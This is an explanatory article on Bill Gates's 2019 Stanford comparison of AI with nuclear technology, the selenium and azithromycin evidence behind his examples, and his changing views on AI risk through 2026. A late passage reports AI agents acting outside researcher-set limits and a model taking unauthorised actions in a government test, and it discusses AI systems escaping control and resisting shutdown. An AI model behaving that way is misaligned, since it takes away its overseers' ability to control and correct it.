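# Bill Gates's 2019 comparison of AI with nuclear technology

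## What did Gates say at Stanford in March 2019?

On 18 March 2019 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said artificial intelligence (AI) was one of the few technologies that are "both promising and dangerous", and named nuclear weapons and nuclear energy as earlier examples. He was answering a question from two students at the launch of a research institute at Stanford University. His answer was only a few sentences long, in a conversation mostly about health and schools, but several news reports led with it.

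By then Gates had been out of full-time work at Microsoft for more than ten years. According to the day's official programme, Stanford HAI's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Symposium*, he founded the company with Paul Allen in 1975 and moved in 2008 to full-time work at the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, which he co-chaired with Melinda Gates. The foundation spends heavily on fighting disease in poor countries and on education. So he came to Stanford largely as a funder looking for uses for AI, which explains much of what he chose to talk about.

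The new body was the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Its directors were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had run Stanford's AI laboratory, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost of the university. Adams reported in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that the institute had 200 participating faculty from all seven of the university's schools and planned to hire at least 20 more. The programme lists three founding ideas. AI should take on more of the versatility and depth of the human intellect. The people who develop AI should study its effects on society as they work and let the findings guide them. AI's purpose should be to enhance humanity, not to diminish or replace it.

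In March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, AI was narrow by later standards. Programs that could beat any human at particular tasks, such as playing Go or recognising images and speech, first appeared around 2015, according to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building more general systems. They were weak outside those tasks. At the launch, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that AI systems had trouble generalising from a few examples, which children do well, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford's New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019).

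Even so, the mood in the hall was uneasy. According to Axios' *AI's uneasy coming of age* (2019), Li asked from the stage whether it was possible to have the good without the bad, and Etchemendy told reporters that the builders of the internet had been naive about its harms and that AI called for people to be "100 times more vigilant". Stanford's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, spoke of job insecurity, AI-generated content on social media and biased algorithms. More than 900 people attended, including Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, former US secretaries of state who had both negotiated nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union. Gates was almost certain to be asked about ethics, and with that audience it was not surprising that his answer mentioned nuclear weapons.

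### The question and the answer

The programme called the session "A Conversation with Bill Gates" and gave it an hour, straight after lunch. His interviewers were Amy Jin, a 19-year-old in her first year at Harvard, and Stephanie Tena-Meza, a high-school student from Salinas, California. Both had been through AI4ALL, a summer programme that Li and colleagues started at Stanford in 2015 to bring young women into AI research. (Melinda Gates later coordinated an early round of funding that helped to turn it into a national non-profit, so this was a friendly setting.)

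Jin and Tena-Meza spoke first, so Gates had less than the full hour. Jin described her work with a team on a system that tracked surgeons' hands in videos of gall bladder operations and graded their skill, and Tena-Meza described her work on measuring water quality in the Colorado River. *Stanford's Human-Centered AI Launch Symposium*, a recap in the online AI magazine The Gradient, gives timestamps about 37 minutes apart for the start of Gates's keynote and the start of the next talk.

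Gates compared AI with nuclear technology after two graduates of Stanford AI4ALL asked him about the challenges around ethics in AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Bill Gates joins graduates of Stanford AI4ALL in a fireside chat* (2019). He began, "The world hasn't had that many technologies that are both promising and dangerous." The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* (2019), published in the student newspaper the next morning, has the fullest version of what followed. It gives his next sentence as, "We had nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, and so far so good."

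HAI's writer paraphrased that second sentence as a mention of nuclear energy and nuclear weapons, and omitted "so far so good". In its place, the HAI account includes Gates's remark that the power of AI is so great that it "will change society in some very deep ways", and his compliment to Stanford for "stepping up". The two versions are compatible, and Gates probably said all of it.

Still, the wording "so far so good" comes from only one newspaper's transcription, and reporters in the hall sometimes recorded Gates's words differently. For instance, Axios and the technology site CNET both quoted him on the early days of personal computing, and their versions differ by a few words but have the same meaning. The wording of the nuclear comparison's opening sentence is more reliable, since the Daily, HAI and CNET all quote it identically.

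The missing phrase changes the tone of Gates's comparison between AI and the bomb. In it, he gave a favourable opinion of how the nuclear case had gone: people had lived with a dangerous technology for more than seventy years and the worst had not happened. "So far" allows that the luck or the good management might run out, but a listener who heard the whole answer would have taken away some reassurance along with the worry.

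The claim was also modest. Gates put AI in a small class of technologies that hold both great promise and great danger. In his reported remarks, he did not say that AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, that governments should control it in the same way, or which dangers he had in mind.

The Daily's reporters made stronger claims than Gates did in the passage they quoted. They introduced it by saying that he had compared AI "in both constructive and destructive power" to the development of nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that drives both reactors and bombs. In the quotation, Gates does not mention fission or compare how powerful the two technologies are.

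### His other worries

Gates came closest to developing the comparison when he talked about government. The Daily's reporters wrote that governments had developed nuclear reactors and weapons almost entirely on their own, whereas university laboratories and private companies were leading the work in AI. Gates told the audience that, as a result, people in government did not look on AI "in the same way they did with previous technologies". It is hard to tell how much of the contrast was his own, because the first half is paraphrase and the quotation mentions only "previous technologies". But the conclusion is his, and the difference is real. A government that builds a technology knows what exists and who has it, whereas officials had to learn this about AI from the universities and companies building it. HAI had its own plans in this area, and its programme advertised a "Congressional AI and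 Cyber Boot Camp" for that summer.

Most of his remaining remarks on risk are recorded in one article, CNET's *Bill Gates says AI should improve education and medicine* (2019), which the news aggregator MacSurfer also carried. One of these remarks was about deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, in which engineers train many-layered neural networks on data. Training adjusts a vast number of numerical settings that no engineer wrote by hand, so even the builders often cannot explain why a system gave a particular answer. "It is troubling that today's deep learning systems are mostly opaque," Gates said. He hoped somebody would make them easier to explain without hurting their performance.

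That was a common complaint in 2019. Two Stanford law professors, David Engstrom and Daniel Ho, also raised it later that afternoon. They argued that government agencies promise the public clarity and transparency, and that deep learning could not yet deliver either.

He also said that the United States, which had been in a "totally unique position" for most earlier breakthroughs, now led in a less dominant way. In ten years, he said, the researchers who worked out how best to build an AI that reads scientific papers and finds advances in biology might not be American. CNET's summary was that the country had lost its technological edge over others. That is stronger than what Gates said, since he calls the US "still very much the leader" in the quotation that follows.

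Gates was talking about his own record when he discussed personal computing. He said that nobody had foreseen, when he was at Microsoft, that the freedom computers gave people would affect society so dramatically, and that the public was "just beginning to debate" those effects in 2019. CNET's report connects this to the problems of social networks, and Axios describes it as a remark about the information free-for-all that social media had become. This is perhaps his most useful remark that day for understanding what he meant by "dangerous". It describes a technology that spread for decades before its makers understood its effects, and it involves no bomb or single disaster.

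On privacy, by contrast, Gates worried about too much caution. To learn what makes a good teacher or keeps a pupil interested, researchers need longitudinal data, which follow the same pupils over years. Gates called the privacy concerns about such records "appropriate", but he feared that unless people found creative ways to give researchers access while still protecting pupils, education would "default to the datasets not being there". This mattered to him because he regarded machine learning in education research as "a desert" and wanted the field, in which his foundation works, to catch up with medicine.

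Gates did not think AI had achieved much yet. Of the areas where it had helped society so far, he said, "I won't say there are that many." This is slightly at odds with the HAI account, in which he is much more optimistic and credits AI with already improving health in the developing world. He most likely saw the health work as the exception. He spent much of the session on it, citing examples such as selenium for pregnant women and a cheap antibiotic for children, and he hoped AI would help schools next.

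None of these worries depends on an AI more capable than the systems of 2019. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) quotes Gates as saying in January 2015 that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. No written account of the Stanford session reports him mentioning it or autonomous weapons. None quotes him on job losses either, although California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made those a theme of his own speech that afternoon.

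This does not prove that Gates did not discuss the subjects. Together, the accounts quote a few hundred words from more than half an hour of talk, and according to The Gradient's recap, the questions extended to the responsible development of AI. Stanford (2019) posted a video of the keynote two days after the event, and only the full recording could settle the question. If he did bring up superintelligence, the written accounts suggest that no reporter thought it worth mentioning. The press readily picked up his nuclear comparison, so it would probably also have reported a vivid remark about machines outthinking people.

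### How the answer became a warning

CNET's mild headline, that Gates wanted AI to improve education and medicine, was fair to the talk. CNET put the nuclear comparison in the line beneath. But its opening paragraph connected the two by reasoning that AI could harm people or help them, so to make sure it helped, "we should put AI to work improving health and education". Nothing CNET quoted from Gates makes that connection. He recommended health and education as areas where AI could do a great deal of good, but he did not say, in any surviving record, that using AI there would remove the danger.

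Once that "so" was circulating, other writers could reverse it. On 20 March an anonymous blog ran The World of Tech's *Bill gates compared artificial intelligence to nuclear weapons* (2019). The headline omits nuclear energy, the hopeful half of the pair. The text says people should develop AI in peaceful fields such as education and medicine, "otherwise, we all can expect trouble", and its version of the quotation calls the technologies "very dangerous". The blog also calls HAI an institute of "anthropocentric" artificial intelligence, so the story had probably been translated into another language and back. An obscure blog matters little by itself, but this one shows how few steps it took to turn a balanced sentence into a threat.

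The trade press took a similar step in more polite terms. On 8 April, Harton (2019), in *Bill Gates Warns of Using AI For the Wrong Reasons*, rewrote the CNET story for My TechDecisions, a site for technology managers. The article repeats CNET's quotations and adds no new ones. Gates does not warn about wrong reasons in any of them, or discuss reasons for using AI at all. The headline presents CNET's inference that health and education are the right uses of AI as Gates's own statement, and turns it into a warning against wrong ones.

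HAI's website lists another article, titled *We're not prepared for the promise of artificial intelligence, experts warn*, together with the news that Gates had given the keynote. The headline's warning came from the day as a whole, although a reader could easily take Gates for one of the experts. The closest match in the reported speeches is Newsom's line that "we are not prepared as a society to deal with it".

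Accounts written for readers inside the field had a different emphasis. The Gradient's recap says that Gates kept returning to health care, and it omits the nuclear comparison. HAI's account includes the comparison, but well down the page, after the passages on premature births and classroom computers. HAI was the host and had good reason to prefer a hopeful story, so its emphasis alone is weak evidence. The Gradient's three writers had less at stake, although one worked in a Stanford research group, and they came away with much the same impression.

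Fortune (2023) reported that Gates compared AI with nuclear weapons again in a July 2023 essay. By then, chatbots had made the subject much less abstract. In 2019, the press made his hopes as well as his fears sound more certain than he had. CNET reported that a trial of selenium supplements would show in 18 months whether they helped 20,000 women, but Harton wrote that the programme was already "likely to help" them.

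## Did his health and education examples hold up?

At Stanford, Gates based his case for AI's promise on two examples from his foundation's health work, selenium for pregnant women and a cheap antibiotic for children, and on his hopes for AI in schools. The antibiotic does save lives in some places, but researchers discovered this without machine learning. The evidence for selenium has turned out to be weak. In schools, AI tutors helped pupils in one experiment and harmed their learning in another.

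### Selenium and premature birth

According to CNET, Gates said that AI had analysed genetic data from 23andMe, which sells home DNA tests, and found that a shortage of selenium, a dietary mineral, might be linked to premature births in Africa. Gates expected "about 15 percent reduction in prematurity" from the programme for 20,000 women, which was due to report in 18 months, and that reduction would save about 80,000 lives a year across Africa as a whole.

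Gates had been more careful a month earlier in *9 things that surprised us in 2018*, the annual letter he wrote with Melinda Gates. He wrote that selenium "could one day be a cheap and easy solution" if the link proved substantial. He did not mention AI in that passage.

The genetic study behind the claim, which the Gates Foundation helped to fund, was published in September 2017. The researchers used data from 43,568 women of European ancestry who had given 23andMe their DNA and reported how long their first pregnancy lasted. At each of more than 15 million points in the genome, they tested whether women with one version of the DNA had longer pregnancies than women with another. With that many tests, the usual one-in-twenty standard of significance would produce nearly 800,000 false positives even if no point affected pregnancy length. The researchers therefore set a much stricter standard,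 five in a hundred million, and checked their best candidates against data from 8,643 women in Nordic studies, where six regions of the genome held up.

One of those regions contains EEFSEC, a gene that helps cells build selenium into proteins. Each copy of the variant there was associated with a difference of about one day in the length of pregnancy. The researchers did not measure selenium levels, and they warned that the result might not apply to women of other ancestries. They still thought selenium deserved further study, partly because Malawi has the world's highest risk of preterm birth and widespread selenium deficiency.

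Calling this AI is a stretch. The researchers ran a genome-wide association study, which at its core uses regression, a standard statistical technique, to test genetic variants one at a time. Machine-learning textbooks cover regression, so the label is not strictly false, but the researchers did not train a system to find patterns among the variants. The claim about AI seems to be Gates's own rather than a reporter's interpretation, since Stanford HAI quotes him as crediting AI with the ability to "find some really low-cost interventions" in the data on premature birth and malnutrition.

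In *Association of maternal prenatal selenium concentration and preterm birth*, Monangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) used Gates Foundation funding to measure selenium in stored maternal blood samples from 9,946 births, in 17 groups of women on several continents. The result depended on how they combined the groups. When they assumed that selenium had the same effect everywhere, each extra 15 nanograms per millilitre of blood plasma or serum was associated with about 5% lower odds of preterm birth. When they allowed the effect to vary from place to place, as the data strongly suggested it did, the association was no longer statistically significant. Nearly all of the association came from the Malawi and Liverpool data. Women in Zambia had the lowest average selenium of any group but showed no significant association.

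Gates's figure of 15% somewhat resembles the Malawi result. Each extra 15 nanograms of selenium went with 22% lower odds of preterm birth, or 15% lower after the researchers adjusted for which of four sites a woman attended. Most of that pattern came from Namwera, a mountain site where women had the least selenium and the most preterm births. Low selenium may have caused the early births, or the women of Namwera may have differed in some other way, such as diet or income. *Selenium and Pregnancy* (2021), a summary from Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that coordinated the work, concluded that selenium supplements for whole populations appear "to have limited value".

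No published trial appears to match Gates's description of the programme for 20,000 women, whose results were due around September 2020 on his timetable. A year after that date, Monangi and colleagues were still calling for a placebo-controlled trial in high-risk women, which would be odd if one of that size had just finished. The programme may never have started. It is also possible that CNET's reporter, whose article gives the 20,000 only in paraphrase, mistook a plan to study women's blood for a plan to give them supplements. However, Gates's own words about the reduction he expected do sound like a description of a trial.

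There has been one encouraging experiment, on a much smaller scale. *Maternal Selenium and Iodine Nutritional Status and Perinatal Outcomes* (2026), a review, describes a placebo-controlled trial among pregnant women with HIV in Nigeria. Of those who took selenium daily, 5.6% gave birth early, compared with 15.6% of those on placebo. The trial had only 180 women, so the difference was about nine births, and the plausible reduction in risk ranges from 4% to 89%. The trial was already under way when Gates spoke.

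The review contrasts that result with a later one from Guatemala, India and Pakistan. In *A Multicountry Analysis of Maternal Selenium Status in Pregnancy and Lactation*, Gilley, Westcott and colleagues (2026) studied 898 women from a trial of a supplement that contained selenium and many other nutrients. They found no link between a woman's selenium level and premature birth. The supplement also did little to raise selenium levels in the blood, which is a problem for any plan that depends on handing it out. A 15% reduction in premature births across Africa now looks very unlikely, but a benefit in badly deficient areas like Namwera remains possible because the sample included only 80 premature births and no women from Africa.

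### The two-cent antibiotic

Azithromycin, a common antibiotic, was a stronger example. The Stanford Daily quotes Gates as saying that a two-cent dose once a year "saves a hundred thousand lives" when children in some countries receive it. While discussing gut microbes, whose effects on health are hard to separate with traditional methods of analysis, he said he did not believe anyone could have handled "the dimensionality of this problem" without machine learning.

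The discovery came from efforts to control trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. Health workers were already giving azithromycin to whole communities to control it, and researchers noticed that fewer children died. *Mass drug administration of antibacterials* (2022), a review of the trials up to then, describes one in Ethiopia in 2005–06 in which deaths among children aged one to five fell by almost half.

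*Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (Keenan, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial, MORDOR, that directly tested the effect on deaths. It covered about 190,000 children in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania. The researchers randomly assigned whole communities to azithromycin or a placebo and offered a dose to every child from one month old up to the age of five. They did this every six months, four times in all, rather than once a year as Gates had said. Deaths from all causes were 13.5% lower in the azithromycin communities. The reduction was largest in Niger, at about 18%, and was statistically significant on its own only there.

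None of this needed machine learning. In MORDOR, which Keenan and colleagues described as a "large simple trial", researchers gave some communities the drug and others a placebo, then counted the deaths. Gates may have been thinking of separate research into why the drug works, since samples of gut microbes do produce the kind of data he described. Haidara, Adubra and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Mass Azithromycin Provision for Infants in Mali and Survival* that the mechanism "remains uncertain".

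Later trials have mostly been about whom to treat. Giving an antibiotic to millions of healthy children makes bacteria more likely to become resistant to it, so in 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised countries considering the policy to limit it to infants under one year, the group in which MORDOR had found the largest effect. Nobody had yet tested that narrower policy. O'Brien, Arzika and colleagues did so in Niger in a trial called AVENIR, also with Gates Foundation money, and reported the results in *Azithromycin to Reduce Mortality* (2024). Some communities received azithromycin for all children aged 1 to 59 months, some for infants only and some not at all, again with four rounds six months apart.

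Among the 382,586 children in AVENIR, treating the whole age group reduced deaths by 14%, close to the MORDOR result. Treating infants alone reduced infant deaths by 6%, a difference well within the range of chance. Oddly, infants did better when the older children around them took the drug too, with a death rate 17% lower than with placebo, according to *Mass azithromycin distribution and antibiotic resistance in the gut and nasopharynx* (2026).

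Other trials of the infants-only approach have been just as disappointing. Haidara and colleagues gave 149,201 infants in 1,151 villages in Mali either a placebo, azithromycin twice a year, or azithromycin four times a year. The yearly death rates were effectively the same, at 11.9, 11.8 and 11.3 per 1,000 respectively. *Integration of azithromycin mass administration to 1–11-month-old children* (2026) reports death rates of 2.6 per 1,000 with azithromycin and 2.5 without it in a trial of about 300,000 children in Burkina Faso. An earlier trial there gave the drug to individual infants at routine check-ups and found no protection either. Ouattara, Sié and colleagues analysed that trial by cause of death in *Cause-Specific Mortality among Infants in a Randomized Controlled Trial of Azithromycin* (2024).

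One likely explanation is that the drug protects infants mainly by reducing infection around them. Haidara and colleagues point out that malaria causes a larger share of deaths among older children, who also carry more of the dangerous gut bacteria. Treating older children would leave less disease to pass on. Falling death rates may also help explain the result. Infant mortality in the Malian villages was about half what the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial, which left fewer deaths for any treatment to prevent.

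The evidence is mixed even for the wider age group. A trial in Mali and Burkina Faso from 2014 to 2016 found no reduction in deaths when children up to the age of five received azithromycin on top of seasonal malaria drugs. *Mass Azithromycin Distribution and Cause-Specific Mortality among Children Ages 1–59 Months Old* (Sié, Ouattara and colleagues, 2025) describes the more recent CHAT trial, which covered 341 communities in Burkina Faso where children also received malaria drugs. Deaths were 18% lower with azithromycin, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. On balance, the evidence still favours a real effect in places where many children die.

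In AVENIR, giving azithromycin to all young children prevented about two deaths a year for every 1,000 children. At that rate, a programme would have to reach about 50 million children a year to save the 100,000 lives Gates mentioned. Niger, Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali now run large programmes for everyone aged 1 to 59 months, so the figure is plausible. But it was a potential benefit that depended on governments using the drug very widely, which they were not doing in March 2019. The benefit may also shrink as child mortality falls or resistance spreads.

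### Computers and AI in schools

Gates said the value of computers in education so far was "essentially nil" in CNET's version and "virtually nil" in HAI's. He joked that this was good news because schools with computers were "just as bad as the ones without them", so computers had not widened the gap between rich and poor pupils.

This fits poorly with his enthusiasm for classroom software in his annual letter a month earlier. He wrote that digital lessons that adjust their questions to each pupil had reached thousands of American classrooms, and that more than 3,000 schools were teaching Big History, a free digital course that he funds. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because his evidence in the letter was that schools had adopted the software, and a school can do that without its pupils learning any more.

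At Stanford, Gates said he hoped AI would help identify what makes teaching good, so that other schools could copy it. He said "the best teacher ever" might have lived 100 years ago because people had learned so little about education since, and that nobody could say the same of doctors.

The first AI tool to reach schools was the chatbot, which pupils can use as a tutor or as a source of answers. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested both uses with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and others with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and held back the answers. Both groups did much better than other students while they had this help. In a later exam without it, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those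 who had never had a chatbot. The hint-giving version largely avoided this harm, but its users did not do clearly better in the exam than students who had never had a chatbot.

A trial at Harvard was more favourable. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had 194 physics students take one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in a well-run class. The students learned more from the tutor, in less time. The result is impressive given the strong alternative, but it covers two lessons with motivated students at a very selective university. It is weak evidence of how AI tutoring would affect struggling pupils over a whole school year, which was the problem Gates cared about.

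Both experiments tested AI as a teacher's substitute or assistant, so they do not bear much on Gates's hope that AI would explain why some teachers succeed. He offered no results to support that hope in 2019.

The promise he described was therefore mostly a forecast, as was the danger. His one solid success, azithromycin, is a good argument for large randomised trials. So is selenium, where a promising genetic clue has not yet led to a treatment that works. If AI finds more such clues, researchers will still have to test them on thousands of people over several years. Gates also said that day that he could not name many areas where AI had already helped society, which was closer to the truth than his examples.

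## How did his view of AI's dangers change between 2015 and 2026?

Gates's fears about AI changed far more than his hopes for it. In 2015 he worried about superintelligence, which he thought was decades away. Then, for several years, he told people that the risks were manageable, and he made the nuclear comparison during this calmer period, in 2019. By September 2026 he was saying that AI could already help a terrorist kill hundreds of millions of people. His hopes changed little after 2019, and in 2026 he was still writing about better diagnosis, help for teachers and advice for poor farmers.

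### Superintelligence at a distance, 2015–2019

Gates gave an early, widely reported warning about AI in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he expected them to be intelligent enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and did not understand why some people were not worried, but he proposed no policy.

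Two months later he explained his reasoning at the Boao Forum in China, where Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, interviewed him and Musk together. Gates argued that the human brain runs a general-purpose learning algorithm on very slow hardware, and that nobody had yet reproduced this algorithm in software. Once somebody did, he said, the machine could read everything on the internet and would surpass human ability almost at once, perhaps before its builders realised it had caught up.

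Musk made a nuclear comparison in the same conversation, having already written on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He said that releasing nuclear energy is easy but containing it safely is very hard, so AI researchers should put far more effort into safety than into making AI more powerful. Gates had therefore heard the comparison at least four years before he made his own at Stanford. Musk used it to describe the control problem, the difficulty of keeping an AI more capable than people acting as people intend, while Gates in 2019 used it to describe a technology that people can use well or badly.

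In a joint interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for WSJ. Magazine in September 2017, Gates disagreed with Musk about urgency, saying that the control problem was not imminent and that people should not panic about it. He had also put the danger decades away in 2015, but at that time he was complaining about people who were not worried, rather than disagreeing with someone who worried more than he did. The danger he wanted a policy for in 2017 was unemployment. That February he had told the news site Quartz that governments should tax robots that replace workers, partly to slow automation.

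The Stanford remark fits this pattern, since none of Gates's recorded worries there involved superintelligence. He was also more relaxed than in 2015. At Stanford he said "so far so good", while at Boao in 2015 he had wondered how anyone could fail to see the size of the challenge.

### Comfort from the past, 2023–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following March Gates responded with an essay, *The Age of AI has begun*, which called AI as revolutionary as mobile phones and the internet. He returned to the control problem and asked whether a machine might decide that humans were a threat, or stop caring about them. He thought it possible, but no more urgent than before, because recent advances had not brought such a machine much closer. It might be a decade or a century away. He was more concerned that AI would bypass the poor. Market forces would not naturally produce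 AI products for them, he wrote, so governments and philanthropists would have to step in.

Later that month Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gates opposed the pause. In a May interview with ABC News, *Bill Gates talks concerns over artificial intelligence* (2023), he explained why developers should not pause and how nuclear energy could help meet climate goals. Gates founded TerraPower, which designs nuclear reactors, so he believes in and has put money into the energy half of his comparison between AI and nuclear technology.

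Gates endorsed a much darker view only once that year. According to Henshall (2023), in *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, he signed a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it was in tension with his essays, but the statement is a single sentence that gives no probability or date, so a person could sign it and still think the danger remote. That seems to have been Gates's position, since he held that thinking about longer-term risks should not come at the expense of immediate ones.

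Gates set out AI's immediate risks in a July 2023 essay. The five that Henshall lists are deepfakes and misinformation, cyberattacks, job losses, biased or invented answers, and students who never learn to write. The list does not include biological weapons, and Gates deliberately left out AI systems that develop their own goals.

Gates offered a precedent for most of the five risks. He argued that people would learn to distrust deepfakes, as they had learned to distrust emails from supposed Nigerian princes. New technologies had destroyed jobs before, but they had also created others. When cars proved dangerous, governments introduced speed limits, safety standards and drunk-driving laws rather than banning them. Gates wrote in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* that "the benefits will be massive", and that "we have done it before" was the best reason to think people could manage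 the risks.

Nuclear weapons were one of these precedents. Discussing the danger of an arms race in AI-powered cyberweapons, Gates pointed to the nonproliferation regime, the treaties, inspections and export controls that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He wrote that the regime had faults but had "prevented the all-out nuclear war that my generation was so afraid of", as quoted in Fortune. He suggested that governments consider a global body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons.

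At Stanford in 2019, Gates said that nuclear technology had gone well so far. In this 2023 passage, he explains why and draws a policy from it. His explanation is shaky, because the nonproliferation regime mainly limits which countries get the bomb. The war his generation feared was between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both already had it. Fear of retaliation probably did more than inspections to prevent that war, and some luck helped too.

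Gates was still optimistic in early 2024. Fortune (2024) reported in February that he had dismissed fears of mass unemployment and rising inequality, and had talked of a world in which machines could make all the food and people worked three days a week. He had been more concerned in 2017, when he supported a tax on robots.

### Alarm, 2026

Gates had warned in a 2015 talk that the world was not ready for a pandemic. In January 2026 he focused his worries about AI on biological weapons. In a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes, he wrote that "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic" was that a non-government group would use open-source AI tools to design a bioterrorism weapon. He named job disruption as the other main problem and called both "real risks that we need to do a better job managing". He had also discussed managing AI's risks in 2023, but by 2026 he no longer thought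 they were being managed well.

The larger change came on 26 August, when he published a long blog essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026). He wrote that, in terms of fairness, AI would be "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". Long extracts in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, published as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), describe three risks.

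The first is that many jobs will disappear for good. Gates expected clerks, sales staff, software engineers and paralegals to be among the first affected, and thought that capable robots would begin to compete for some physical jobs, such as those in construction and hospitality, by the end of the decade. He said that once one company automated and cut its prices, its competitors would have to automate too or lose their customers. The turning point would come when AI made almost no errors in a job, because companies would then have every reason to remove the human supervisor. He conceded that the effect so far was limited. His main evidence of job losses was that employment had fallen among young workers in the most exposed occupations, but not among their older colleagues.

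The second risk is that AI will let criminals with little skill do much more harm, through fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Gates added that AI could strengthen those who already have power, for instance by giving governments autonomous weapons and cheaper surveillance. The third risk is that AI will replace human relationships, above all for children, and weaken people's ability to think for themselves. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) says he also warned of systems that humans might struggle to control, though this problem is not one of the three headings.

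Gates wanted new institutions first. Every country would need a body to set priorities across government departments, because a labour ministry does not understand safety risks and a competition regulator does not understand how AI affects children. The world would also need an international organisation. He proposed taxing robots and AI tokens (the small units of text by which companies meter the use of their models). He also proposed reserving some work for people, an idea he called "Human Reserved", but admitted he did not know who would decide which work to reserve or how to stop companies evading the rules.

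He was blunter in a series of interviews promoting the essay. He told The New York Times that the technology industry was knowingly playing down the threats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reprinted the story. He also returned to the nuclear comparison. *Билл Гейтс сравнил искусственный интеллект с ядерной энергетикой* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, reports that he told CNN AI was like nuclear energy, in that one could ask whether it was a weapon or a source of power, but a thousand times bigger.

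In September he dropped the balance altogether. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him telling Ezra Klein of The New York Times, "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing." He said on *Meet the Press* that AI was powerful enough to drive events that "cause a billion deaths", and told Klein that its ability to help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions "exists today". *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gates dated the change to early 2026, when he thought AI had crossed danger thresholds in both biology and hacking. In the remarks that Osmonbekov quotes, Gates does not explain how he arrived at the numbers. To explain his alarm, he said that designing a pathogen worse than smallpox used to take the resources of a state, and that a small group could now do it with AI.

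Within weeks, Gates was again describing AI's benefits as well as its dangers. In an interview Vatican media published on 13 October, he said that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and potentially more beneficial than nuclear energy. Only translations and summaries are easy to find, and they differ on how much he hedged. The headline of Secolo d'Italia's *IA, parla Bill Gates* (2026) applies "potentially" only to the benefit, while *比尔·盖茨最新专访* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary, says in some places that AI is more dangerous and in others that it may be. Either way, he paired danger with benefit as he had at Stanford in 2019, but now put AI ahead of nuclear technology on both.

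Musk had said much the same about nuclear weapons in 2014. Gates, who had sounded calmer than Musk for years, reached the claim for different reasons. He told interviewers in September that the "imminent risk" was people misusing AI, which outweighed the longer-term risk of systems escaping human control. He thought a kill switch would not be enough, because AI could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and the authorities needed records of how people were using it.

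Gates thus still saw loss of control as a later problem, as he had in 2015, 2017 and 2023. Events were making that view harder to defend. Osmonbekov's article also reports that OpenAI had just paused training for the second time in under three months because its agents had acted outside the limits its researchers had set, and that Anthropic had halted some training after one of its models took unauthorised actions in a British government test. None of these incidents was an AI takeover, but both companies treated them as a current problem.

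### From essays to legislation

On 4 December 2026, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates urged American legislators to make AI their top priority. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, counts seven steps in Gates's plan and quotes him as saying that he had always wanted technology to go as fast as possible but that with AI "my feelings are different".

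In *比尔·盖茨致信美国国会* (2026), the Chinese news site Ifeng reports that Gates wanted the new Congress to act in its first 100 days. Companies would have to give the government safety evaluations of their most capable models before releasing them. Above a certain level of capability, they would face limits on releasing models in a form that lets users remove the safeguards, and a federal regulator would have the power to enforce this. AI companions for children would need age checks, and a new office in the executive branch would coordinate policy. He also asked for common rules on cyberattacks and biological threats among the major powers, including the United States and China, with progress before the next G7 summit, although China is not in the G7.

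Gates had also become more worried about unemployment. In his August essay, he noted that a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. He said AI might not cause anything similar, but its effects would not fade with the business cycle as the Depression's had. By December, he was telling the country to prepare for job losses on the scale of the Depression, according to *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026). This was not necessarily a prediction, but in early 2024 he had not thought even preparation necessary.

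Throughout, he never supported a pause. In August he wrote that people needed time to prepare, and he warned that without solutions some groups might try to stop AI altogether, which he plainly did not want. In the October interview he said that basic safety checks need not slow progress noticeably. In September he repeated his complaint from Stanford that governments lacked the expertise on AI that they had built on nuclear weapons.

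### What became of the argument from precedent

Gates reversed his view most sharply on whether history is a good guide to AI. In July 2023, his best reason for confidence was the past. In August 2026, he wrote that this time really was different and criticised people who expected the transition to resemble earlier ones.

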